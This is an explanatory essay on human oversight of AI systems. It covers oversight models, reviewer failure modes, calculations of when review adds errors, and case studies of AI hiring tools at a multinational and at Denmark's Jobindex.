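# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems: what it protects against, and how experts and developers shape it

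## What a human in the loop is, and what the arrangement is meant to prevent

A human in the loop is a person who must decide, correct or approve before the output of an AI system takes effect. Examples are a recruiter who goes through an algorithm's shortlist before anyone gets an interview, and a programmer who must approve each command before a coding agent runs it. A reviewer is the person whose task is to check, correct, approve or refuse the output, and an override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the output.

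Policymakers favour keeping a human in the loop. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and to keep room for human discretion. It also reports the objection that organisations often bring in AI because human experts make mistakes, and then appoint the same experts to catch the AI's mistakes. Whether the person overseeing the AI prevents harm depends on what they can see, what they can change and how long they can keep paying attention.

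### In, on and over the loop

Suppose a navigation app finds a faster route during a trip. If the app keeps to the old route until the driver accepts the new one, the driver is in the loop. If the app switches by itself but the driver can switch it back, the driver is on the loop, meaning that the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. If the app switches and the driver can't switch it back, the driver is out of the loop.

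"Over the loop" means the same as "on the loop". The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, uses the terms interchangeably and gives the example of a GPS device that offers several routes and lets the driver change the plan on the way. Strictly speaking, a driver who picks a route at the start is in the loop for that choice and on the loop for the rest of the trip.

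*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what would happen without the person. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution; Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, change or overrule it from outside, like a switch. If the reviewer falls asleep, the process stops when they are in the loop but lets everything through when they are on it.

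On the scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, a level 5 computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while a level 6 computer gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The levels are adjacent, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because if the human doesn't respond, the computer acts only at level 6.

A gate guarantees only that a person acts. Someone who clicks "approve" on every output without judging any of them is still in the loop by this definition. Such routine approval, given without the time, information or authority to refuse, is ritual sign-off. Baum and Laux deny that it is oversight, a term they reserve for someone who is prepared and able to monitor the system and step in. By their wording, a conscientious doctor who must confirm every diagnosis is both a component of the process and, separately, its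 overseer. The distinction is odd, but the two roles can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates and also watch for unfairness in the ranking. If the only remedy for the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager cannot do both jobs well.

People on the loop can watch a system live, review its logs later, or set limits before it runs. Baum and Laux call these modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. Emergency braking in an automated car happens too fast for a driver to veto, so people can only influence a given braking event in advance, for example by adjusting how sensitive the trigger is.

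### What people expect review to prevent

At its simplest, human review is meant to catch individual wrong outputs. A radiologist reads both the scan and the AI-generated report, and corrects the report if they disagree. This works only if the reviewer has evidence apart from the output. A person who sees only a score of 7 out of 10 has nothing to compare it with.

A model learns from past cases, so when a new case resembles none of them, its output can be wrong yet look as sound as a correct one. A person may notice that the case is unusual, or know a fact that was never in the data. Software can help by referring doubtful cases to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. The decision goes ahead automatically if the set holds one answer, and a person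 chooses if it holds several. On some tasks, limiting the person's choice in this way has made the joint decisions more accurate.

Discrimination and gradual loss of accuracy are much harder for a reviewer to see. If an algorithm rejects qualified women slightly more often than qualified men, each rejection may look defensible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the rates over hundreds of files. Loss of accuracy is similarly hard to spot in single cases, and it happens as patients, prices or language change while the model stays the same. Correcting it requires comparing outputs with what later turned out to be true, then retraining or withdrawing the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns this work to people who see aggregate figures over days or weeks, such as the system's designers.

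When an action can't be undone, such as deleting a database, requiring human approval beforehand has an advantage over relying on someone to stop the system, because the check comes before the damage. The PDPC lists reversibility among the factors for deciding how closely to involve a human, along with the probability and severity of harm. It also concedes that a human in the loop is unworkable in high-speed financial trading. Under Singapore's newer framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, organisations should ensure human accountability at critical points, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026).

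Finally, human review is supposed to make someone accountable for the decision. A named reviewer can give reasons, hear an appeal and change the outcome, and may take more care knowing they might have to. Naming a reviewer achieves this only if that person could have decided otherwise.

### How review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem the system didn't flag even though other evidence shows it. Sterz and colleagues point out that it grows out of sensible behaviour, since it is reasonable to attend to something else when a system is nearly always right. The habit strengthens with each week that passes without a problem, and Parasuraman and Manzey called the result "learned carelessness". Seeing the output also changes how people read the evidence. A judge who has seen a "high risk" score becomes more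 alert to the facts in the file that fit it. Making reviewers think about a case for a while before they decide seems to reduce the bias, though they then like the system less.

Reviewers' attention declines even when the AI makes no recommendation. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at watching for long periods when little happens. A better AI makes those periods longer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so a highly accurate system can become harder to check. Tedium adds to the problem. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months while they reviewed a learning assistant's chats with 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetition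 and doubted that their corrections changed anything.

Too many cases can overwhelm even an alert and motivated reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people develop them. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. If the agency hires no more reviewers, each one has a third as much time per file.

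Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task after relying on automation for it. Gaube and colleagues attribute it to reduced practice and missing feedback, and cite a study of endoscopists among the evidence. A reviewer who no longer does the task unaided gradually loses the ability to recognise a wrong answer. Baum and Laux describe a less visible form, imagining an intensive-care clinician who developed her sense of which patients are in danger through long work with an early-warning system. She can still overrule an alert, but she judges the risk in a way she learned from the system.

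When such failures end in an accident, the reviewer may get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had limited control over an automated system but bears the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, which protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

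One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, letting cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining auxiliary pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

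Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she criticizes most of the coverage for focusing on their mistakes and ignoring the control room's designers, the managers who had tolerated weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe, and the regulators. The plant had no AI, but a reviewer who sees a score without the data behind it is in much the same position as those operators.

### What an effective reviewer needs

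Sterz and colleagues identify four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk.

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference, through a stop button, say, or the authority to disregard a ranking. A dead button is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what may go wrong and which action would help.
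- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it through. A severely sleep-deprived person lacks it, and so may anyone whose job is so dull that their mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the counterexample of a racist who supervises university admissions and overrides the system when it ranks people of colour highly. This person has the other three conditions and uses them to do harm.

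All four conditions come in degrees, and the degree needed depends on the setting. On this account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who lacked any of these three does not deserve the blame, whatever their formal duties were, and blaming them anyway makes them a moral crumple zone. The conditions also help explain how a well-meant rule can backfire. A duty to explain decisions may make reviewers more careful, but if they have to file a report only when they override the system, some may approve outputs that they could have stopped.

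The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. It builds on the four conditions and shares two authors, Baum and Langer, with the earlier paper, so it offers little independent support for them. It divides epistemic access into three questions: whether the right information is available, whether the reviewer notices the relevant signs in it, and whether they interpret those signs correctly. It divides causal power into two: whether the person is able to act, and whether the action is feasible at that moment. Willingness, the closest match to fitting intentions, is one item under the ability to act. Self-control has no separate heading and is treated mainly as a matter of attention.

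The larger change is to make oversight the job of an organisation rather than one person. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight by people who can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight by people who enforce legal and contractual duties. A radiologist can correct a report and also describe the pattern of errors to someone who can check whether the model has drifted. This arrangement is better suited to detecting discrimination and drift than a lone reviewer is, because neither is visible in a single case. However, when the group tried its template on a hiring system with two designated overseers, it found a risk that responsibility would become diffused between them.

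Sterz and colleagues consider a reviewer effective if the four conditions hold, while Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The second standard is better because a capable and well-meaning reviewer can still do damage by changing correct outputs. The framework includes this risk but doesn't quantify it, though a short calculation can.

### When review adds errors

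Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the wrong-override rate, *w*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to a wrong decision. Without review the error rate is *e*. With review it is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

because the uncaught errors remain and the reviewer adds new ones. Review therefore reduces errors only if

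*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *w*

assuming that corrections are right and that all errors cost the same.

If an AI produces 10,000 outputs with a 2% error rate, it makes 200 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them fixes 120. But if the reviewer also wrongly overrides 3% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that creates 294 new errors, and the total rises from 200 to 374. To break even, the reviewer would have to wrongly override only about 1.2% of the correct outputs. A reviewer can add more errors than they fix without being careless, because even though this one leaves 97% of the correct outputs alone, there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one.

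The table keeps the same reviewer and varies the AI.

| AI error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Created | Errors after review | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 240 | 1,040 | 15.0% |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 285 | 485 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 294 | 374 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 297 | 337 | 0.6% |

The same human review that nearly halves a poor system's errors does harm once the AI errs in fewer than about 4.8% of cases. The lower rows may overstate the value of review, since reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

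Whether review is worthwhile also depends on what each kind of error costs. If an uncorrected AI error costs *M* and an error introduced by the reviewer costs *K*, review reduces the total cost of errors when *e* · *c* · *M* > (1 − *e*) · *w* · *K*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. With *e* at 2%, *c* at 60% and *w* at 3%, *M* must be more than 2.45 times *K*. Suppose the reviewer checks 10,000 payments that a fraud filter has cleared, where a missed fraud costs €500 and blocking an honest payment costs €20. The reviewer stops 120 frauds, which saves €60,000, and wrongly blocks 294 honest payments, which costs €5,880. If the same reviewer, with the same rates, checks 10,000 payments that the filter has blocked, the corrections release 120 honest payments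 and save €2,400, but the wrong overrides release 294 frauds and cost €147,000.

Human review also takes time. In the preprint *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) calculates when checking saves more time than it takes. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to clear up if missed. Catching it saves 590 minutes, and at the start of a check, the reviewer has about a one-in-five chance per minute of finding an error if there is one. Checking therefore saves time overall only if the AI's error rate is above 5/590, or roughly 0.85%.

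In the same model, poor review can appear to save time. If the AI is wrong in more than about 8.5% of cases and the reviewer believes it errs a tenth as often as it does, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, so the evidence about people is indirect. The model also leaves out the possibility that a reviewer spoils a correct output, which would make the case for checking weaker than the 0.85% threshold suggests.

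### Estimating the catch rate with planted errors

An organisation cannot calculate *c* from its ordinary records, because a log lists what reviewers changed but not the errors they overlooked. It can estimate *c* by putting outputs that it knows to be wrong into the queue, unmarked, counting how many the reviewer corrects, and withdrawing the rest before they take effect. If the reviewer corrects 60 out of 100, the catch rate is about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. The organisation can estimate *w* in the same way, using outputs that it has verified as correct, but it needs far more of them. If break-even is 1.2%, a *w* of 1% and a *w* of 3% fall on opposite sides of it, but in a sample of 100 they would produce about one and three wrong overrides, a difference too small to distinguish them reliably.

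In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a test of this kind with twelve people who had teaching experience. The participants rated teaching videos while seeing an AI judge's scores. The researchers planted errors by shifting some of these scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and analyzed 26 that a rater could verify from the video. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them that errors had been planted. The raters marked how far they agreed with each score. For a randomly chosen pair of one planted error and one correct score, there was about a 77% chance that they agreed less with the error; guessing would give 50%.

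Dong and colleagues conclude that experts use the judge critically, which seems generous. If every alarm had led to an override, review at those rates would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. But the sample was only twelve videos, and the raters were scoring them rather than deciding whether to approve or block an AI's output.

Planted errors must be about as hard to find as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on psychology papers, started with 100 inserted errors, but they were so basic that the models found them at once. Harder errors came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. Planted errors should also be rare. If they raise the share of wrong outputs in the queue from 2% to 10%, reviewers will probably find errors more easily than usual, and the estimate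 of *c* will be too high.

### Mutual learning

People can change the three rates that the formula takes as given. A reviewer who explains an override gives the developer (the person who builds, trains or adjusts the system) a reason to alter the model, which can lower *e*. The developer can also raise *c* by telling the reviewer where the model tends to fail, so that the reviewer knows where to look. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues had little of this exchange. Their feedback went into the model only once, because the lecturer wanted to judge its quality before students used a changed assistant.

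In mutual learning, developers and domain experts (people trained in the work that the AI supports) do more than exchange feedback. Each group changes how it produces knowledge because of what it learns from the other and from the system. The idea goes back to Scandinavian participatory design, which began in the 1970s, when researchers such as the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with trade unions on the computer systems entering workplaces. Workers had to teach designers about the job, and designers had to teach workers what a computer could do, before anyone could say what a good system would look like. The unions also had the political aim of giving workers a say in technology that would change their jobs.

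Machine learning complicates this exchange. Developers need a ground truth, the answers they treat as correct when they train or test a system, and they often take it from the experts' past decisions. An expert who looks closely at those decisions may find that they contradict each other.

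## Hiring at a multinational: developers and recruiters change each other's methods

Past hiring decisions are a doubtful ground truth because an employer learns how the people it hired turned out, but not how those it rejected would have. Researchers at VU Amsterdam saw developers and recruiters run into this problem while studying the vendor of an AI hiring tool and its main client, a multinational. The study was an ethnography, which involves observing people at work over months or years.

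The research produced four publications. *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) describes the client's human resources (HR) department, where the researchers spent 726 hours over seven months and sat in on 110 meetings and 27 selection events. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), by the same three researchers, focuses on the developers and draws on two years of fieldwork. Van den Broek's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), covers vendor and client over three years and argues that the effects of AI at work are negotiated rather than fixed by the technology. *Is There Fairness in AI?* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2025) returns to HR and examines whose idea of fairness prevailed. Because the fieldwork overlaps, agreement among the four is weaker evidence than agreement among separate studies would be.

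### How the tool scored applicants

The client, which van den Broek and colleagues call MultiCo, sold consumer goods and employed almost 200,000 people. Each year more than 10,000 people applied for about 100 places on its European graduate programmes. Before the company used AI, its HR team saw itself as the guardian of fair selection. The team removed CVs before managers assessed candidates, and pressed managers who rejected someone for poor "cultural fit" to explain what they meant. Managers joked about the "bias-police" but mostly cooperated. One admitted to colleagues that he had ruled out a candidate as soon as he walked in, because of how the candidate walked and spoke, and asked them to challenge him.

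HR hoped that an algorithm would suppress such biases more reliably. The vendor, NeuroYou (also a pseudonym), offered computer games that measure traits such as task-switching, assertiveness and the ability to recognise expressions. It also offered software that analyses speech, intonation and facial expression in recorded video answers. Together they were supposed to cover more than 150 skills and traits. In autumn 2017, HR ran a pilot in which more than 350 current traineeship candidates and 40 top-performing employees, chosen by their appraisal scores, played the games and recorded the videos.

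MultiCo's AI team, which consisted of several data scientists and a People Analytics manager, used the results to build the hiring algorithm. The algorithm extracted the traits of the top performers and compared each new applicant with that profile. An applicant whose traits overlapped with the profile by 95% got a match score of 95. The AI team also calculated a threshold score from the pilot, and HR agreed to reject applicants who scored below it.

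From 2018, selection had four stages:

1. Applicants played the games. Recruiters went through the match scores at weekly meetings and rejected people below the threshold.
2. The remaining applicants recorded video answers. HR considered the algorithm's recommendation unreliable here, so HR staff scored communication skills on a standard form.
3. At an in-house day, junior managers scored social skills in role plays and a structured interview.
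4. A panel of senior managers, who also saw word clouds of each candidate's dominant traits, made the final decision.

HR kept a human in the loop at every stage so that someone could correct the decisions. But the recruiters at the first stage had only a score and a rule about the score, and if they followed the rule, the stage was effectively automatic. The managers at the later stages knew far more about each candidate and could turn down anyone the algorithm had overrated, but they met only the people who had got through. So most of the human review at MultiCo protected the company against hiring weak candidates, while good candidates with low scores depended on the first-stage recruiters, who had the least evidence.

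### What 40 employees can teach a model

The match score measures how closely a candidate resembles a group of successful employees. MultiCo interpreted it as a prediction of success, but the pilot could not provide enough evidence to support that interpretation.

The training data included no employees who had done badly. The other 350 people were candidates, and nobody knew yet how they would perform. If all 40 top performers were persistent, the profile would reward persistence, even if the company's 40 worst employees were just as persistent. The top performers had also all passed MultiCo's earlier selection and then impressed the managers who appraised them. If earlier assessors had always rejected some kind of person who would have thrived, the profile couldn't include that kind of person.

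The sample is also small for so many traits. If analysts compared 40 top performers with 350 other people on 150 traits that had nothing to do with performance, seven or eight traits would still appear to distinguish the top performers by chance, at the usual 5% significance level. A comparison of this size would also detect a real difference of a third of a standard deviation on a trait only about half the time. The 2019 paper reports no test of the profile on employees outside the 40.

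One result of the pilot did impress HR. Assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, but the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers concluded that assessors were not always judging candidates on what made employees successful, and they repeated the example at every final panel. They may have been right, though the evidence was one trait in 40 people. Experts can therefore learn something about their own judgement from an AI project before the system assesses any applicants.

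### Getting experts out of the loop and back in

People often claim that machine learning can discover truths in data that experts miss. Van den Broek and colleagues argued in 2021 that this claim creates a dilemma for developers. A hiring system has little new to offer if it depends on what recruiters already believe, but its results may be useless for hiring if it ignores what they know. The developers in the study set out to get domain experts "out the loop", but the two groups ended up with a hybrid practice that combined machine learning and human expertise.

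Van den Broek and colleagues attribute this outcome to mutual learning. Working closely with the technology prompted both developers and experts to reflect on how they produced knowledge, which led the developers to alternate between excluding the experts' knowledge from the system and including it. The paper concludes that machine learning and domain expertise depend on each other, contrary to the common view that they are rivals.

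The pilot at MultiCo suggests why neither extreme works well. An algorithm that learned "from the data" there was learning from managers' appraisal scores, so it depended on their judgements even if no manager helped to build it. Someone also had to decide that a good appraisal marked a good employee. A model trained instead to copy the assessors' past choices would have reproduced their preference for extraverts.

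The hybrid could also have a commercial explanation, since a vendor with one main client has a reason to bring that client's experts back in whether or not anyone has learned anything. Mutual learning is a stronger claim because it requires both sides to change how they reach conclusions. The 2019 paper contains some evidence that HR did, because the pilot changed what HR told its assessors about bias. It shows less change in the AI team. When the algorithm and the assessors later disagreed, the team's manager doubted the assessors.

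Even when developers and experts learn from each other, the result may not be more accurate. The 2021 argument explains how the two groups came to work together as they did, but not whether the client then hired better trainees. MultiCo's attempts to find that out went badly.

### The threshold in daily use

HR had chosen a fixed threshold so that everyone would face the same test, but once recruiters were using it every week, they had to change it. Germany's management programme attracted so many applicants that recruiters could require a match of at least 85%, while the UK's supply programme received too few for that. Recruiters also made exceptions for some candidates who had narrowly missed the threshold (a typical plea was "Can we give him a chance?") and for candidates with particular languages or educational backgrounds.

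The lower threshold for the British programme reflected how many applicants the company could turn away, which depends on the labour market, and did not correct any error by the algorithm. Letting through an applicant who just missed the threshold comes closer to a correction, because a one-point gap in a score based on 40 people probably means very little. But if recruiters do this only for candidates they like, they bring back the personal preference that the threshold was supposed to remove.

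An HR manager worried about the inconsistency and asked the AI team for different thresholds that would reflect local conditions and then stay fixed for a whole recruitment cycle. The request was sensible because it would have put the recruiters' knowledge of local markets into the rule while limiting their discretion over individuals.

Some applicants also complained that they did not recognise themselves in the results, and others felt that they had been playing a game instead of showing what they could do. HR had told them that the games were impossible to fake, but one candidate described how two people could pass a memory game by photographing the figures. Another applicant, rejected for a very low score, opened a second account with a new email address and scored high. HR rejected him again because his second attempt gave him an unfair advantage. That was a reasonable response to cheating,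 but HR overlooked that if the same person can score very low and then high, the score must partly reflect practice or luck. MultiCo could have learned how much by asking a sample of employees to play twice.

Managers objected to the rejections themselves. One sales manager wanted to hire his intern, who had already proved himself in the job but scored 30% on the assessment. The manager was furious and argued that human assessment should take precedence. HR answered that the process had to be consistent. The intern thought it was "kind of true" that he couldn't concentrate. He was able to finish his internship because it didn't require the test.

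Other managers feared the tool would fill the company with people who were all alike. Some began to look for qualities that the games did not measure. At one in-house day, a manager worried about ending up with "only leaders" and said he also checked whether people let others speak. So the tool changed how managers assessed candidates, even managers who distrusted it.

### Why nobody knew whether the rejections were right

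Several months after the launch, the AI team found that some candidates had bypassed the algorithm. Recruiters had started using it at different times, and one had used the wrong algorithm for another week. As a result, one group of candidates had moved automatically to the next stage regardless of their scores.

The People Analytics manager was dismayed because she had planned to compare candidates from before and after the company introduced the algorithm. She needed everyone in the later group to have gone through the same filter. Otherwise, any difference between the groups would be hard to attribute to the algorithm.

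But the company also learned something from the mistake that it couldn't have learned if everyone had followed the procedure. A man the recruiters called Alex, who had a game score of 83 and a video score of 69, was in the group that had skipped the algorithm. He became the only candidate to receive an offer for the sales programme in Spain. By the time the recruiters discussed his case, the algorithm would have led them to reject him. One of them concluded that success was unpredictable.

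When recruiters follow a threshold strictly, the company observes only the people above it. If some of them do well, the company can confirm that the algorithm can pick good candidates, but it has no record of the good candidates the algorithm rejected. MultiCo's tool could have rejected hundreds of excellent applicants, and the company's reports would still have shown 100 satisfactory trainees. An organisation can plant errors in a reviewer's queue to estimate how many the reviewer catches, but this would not have solved the problem, because the organisation must already know which outputs are wrong.

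Alex's case was therefore a rare test of a rejection by the algorithm, and the assessors disagreed with the decision. But it was only one case, and it relied on the assessors' opinion. Alex declined the offer, so MultiCo never learned how well he would have done the job.

The exceptions that recruiters made on purpose were less informative. If a recruiter lets a low scorer through because of an impressive degree, and the candidate then gets an offer, the offer may reflect the degree and reveal little about low scorers in general. A fair test would choose the exceptions at random. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 100 jobs and 3,000 pass the threshold. The company also admits a random 350 of the 7,000 below it, without telling the assessors who they are. If the match score is unrelated to what assessors value, the 350 should receive about ten of the 100 offers, because they make up just over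 a tenth of the people assessed. If they receive only two or three, the score probably reflects some of what assessors value. To find out whether low scorers would also do worse at the job, the company would have to hire some of them.

MultiCo had no such test to settle a dispute that began in spring 2019, when the People Analytics manager presented results showing that assessors had rejected candidates with match scores as high as 92%. The HR manager asked whether the AI assessment worked, and the People Analytics manager asked whether the human assessment did. The HR manager conceded that either could be failing, since their results clearly differed.

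The mismatch was weaker evidence than either of them seemed to think. Some managers deliberately judged qualities the games didn't measure, so their verdicts should have differed from the algorithm's. Most of the candidates they met had also already passed the threshold, and small differences between high scores may predict little, even if a low score is a useful warning.

The human assessors who made Alex an offer may also have been wrong about him, so the offer does not by itself show that the algorithm made an error. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment published by Monash University, followed applicants' later employment, so it was not limited to people whom one company had hired. Its AI assessment tool predicted their employment success substantially better than human recruiters did, and the recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases. However, the experiment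 tested a different tool, and success in the labour market partly depends on the preferences of other employers.

### Whose version of fairness won

In 2019, the researchers presented their findings as preliminary and described several groups arguing about what fairness required. HR wanted consistency, the managers wanted accuracy, and candidates wanted a real chance to show their abilities. By 2025, van den Broek and colleagues had concluded more firmly that introducing AI had favoured HR's version of fairness and crowded out the ways other experts practised it.

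They explain this by a growing symbiosis between HR's professional mandate for fairness and the AI's procedures, in which each legitimised, shaped and protected the other. The events of 2018 and 2019 partly fit this explanation. HR used the pilot's result about extraversion to persuade managers that they needed the tool, and defended it on grounds of consistency when managers attacked it. Umeå University's *AI and fairness* (2023), a notice for a seminar on what appears to be the same research, describes a similar tension between the fairness encoded in the tool and hiring managers' understanding of fairness in practice.

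HR had good reasons for its position. A manager who wants to hire his own intern may be judging talent well, but he may also be favouring someone he knows over thousands of strangers who never had the chance to impress him. Blind assessment exists to prevent that favouritism. If HR had made an exception for everyone with an influential supporter, the threshold would have applied only to applicants without one.

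However, HR's victory left the review badly organised. In Sterz and colleagues' account, effective oversight requires a reviewer with both the power to change the outcome and enough knowledge to judge it. At MultiCo's first stage, recruiters could let someone through but knew little beyond the score, while the sales manager had seen the intern work but couldn't overrule the rejection. HR could have used the manager's evidence while keeping its procedure consistent. For example, it could have let anyone who had supervised an applicant submit a standard work report, and had someone outside the team review every low scorer with a report.

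The AI's role in HR's victory is less certain. HR already policed managers' biases before the tool arrived, so the tool may have strengthened authority the department already had. HR was also not uniformly supportive of the tool, since an HR manager questioned its validity in the spring of 2019.

Other research suggests that an organisation's prevailing idea of fairness can itself become narrow. King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) reports how 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers talked about AI in hiring. It found that HR leaders and AI companies may sound careful about fairness but treat it as a way to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. An employer that thinks this way may want a human in the loop mainly as protection against complaints, and applicants who never learn why they were rejected are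 unlikely to complain.

### Tools that add candidates

VU Amsterdam's *Practical tips for AI development*, which draws on four years of ethnographic research by a team that included Sergeeva and Huysman, contrasts two recruitment tools. A complex algorithm for matching candidates to jobs failed because it did not fit the recruiters' existing workflow. A simpler tool that drew attention to overlooked candidates succeeded because it met a specific practical need. The team advises developers to support experts' everyday work instead of building the most ambitious system possible.

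The example includes no figures or definition of success, so it can't show that simple tools generally do better. The successful tool also has an advantage unrelated to its simplicity, which is that the recruiter can look at any overlooked candidate it suggests and decide, losing only a few minutes if the suggestion is poor. When MultiCo's tool wrongly gave someone a low score, that person was no longer considered, and nobody had a reason to look again.

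Ethnography is less suited to measuring whether review makes hiring fairer across thousands of decisions, where unfairness can be large. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities found stark racial disparities in AI hiring tools. More than a quarter of Black job seekers' applications went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal discrimination scrutiny.

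Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, measured the gender balance of recruiting with and without AI at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip before doing their own search. The recruiters do not see candidates' names, photos or gender. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025, for which recruiters contacted people about 1.35 million times.

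For each group of jobs, the researchers divided the chance that a recruiter would contact an available woman by the chance for an available man. A ratio below 1 means that women were less likely to be contacted. Where candidates had not stated their gender, the researchers inferred it from their first names. To represent AI without human review, they assumed that Jobindex would automatically contact as many of the algorithm's top candidates as the recruiter had actually contacted.

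| How candidates were chosen | Jobs | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's top candidates, no human | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiter skipped the list and searched alone | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiter used the list and then searched | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| Of these, contacts chosen from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| Of these, contacts found by searching afterwards | 37,070 | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that human and AI recruiting produce fairer results together than either does alone. They report an advantage of 0.063 over recruiters working alone, but the averages, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041. The 0.063 figure matches the difference between 0.876 and 0.813, a comparison that covers only the searches recruiters made after seeing the list.

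Even the smaller advantage may have little to do with the list. Recruiters chose when to use it, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the comparison was not randomized. A recruiter looking for electricians will find fewer women than one looking for secretaries. The algorithm's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they skipped it. For the full lists of 100, the ratio was 0.659 where recruiters used the list and, by the same calculation, about 0.61 where they did not. Recruiters had no influence on these lists, so the gaps of 0.03 to 0.05 must come from the jobs or the available candidates. These gaps are about as large as the advantage that Kaya and Bogers attribute to combining human and AI recruiting.

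The evidence that recruiters improved on the algorithm's suggestions is stronger, because it comes from the same jobs. Where recruiters used the list, automatically contacting its top candidates would have produced a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters chose from it had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters may have been balancing their shortlists, consciously or not, although they could do so only from clues in the CVs because names and gender were hidden. Unlike MultiCo's recruiters at the first stage, they could also read each person's education and experience and search for people the algorithm had left out.

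More careful consideration seems to have helped. When recruiters searched alone, the ratio was 0.687 among the candidates they saw in the results, 0.693 among those whose CVs they opened, and 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suspect the balance varied from month to month because recruiters had less time for each job in busy periods. Recruiters might also consider candidates less carefully if the algorithm were better. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI.

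A more even ratio doesn't prove that recruiters chose better candidates. The main comparison includes everyone with an available CV, whether qualified or not. Men were more likely to be contacted in most of the 87 job categories, including childcare, where women hold 63.7% of the CVs but the ratio was 0.73. Among executives and board members, the ratio was 1.39, in favour of women. Jobindex usually doesn't find out who gets hired, but it does know who responds. Jobs with a more even balance had a very slightly higher share of positive responses, so there was no sign that fairness reduced relevance.

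Jobindex could find out what the list contributes by hiding it for a random half of jobs. The jobs with and without the list would then be similar, so a difference in whom recruiters contacted would no longer depend on which jobs they had chosen to do by hand.

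## Ship-trade analysis: experts who audit and alter an algorithm

Shipping analysts can check their predictions more easily than MultiCo, which rarely learned whether its algorithm had rejected a good applicant, because the applicant was gone. If analysts predict that a tanker will unload in Rotterdam and it unloads in Spain, they can find out within weeks and look for the cause.

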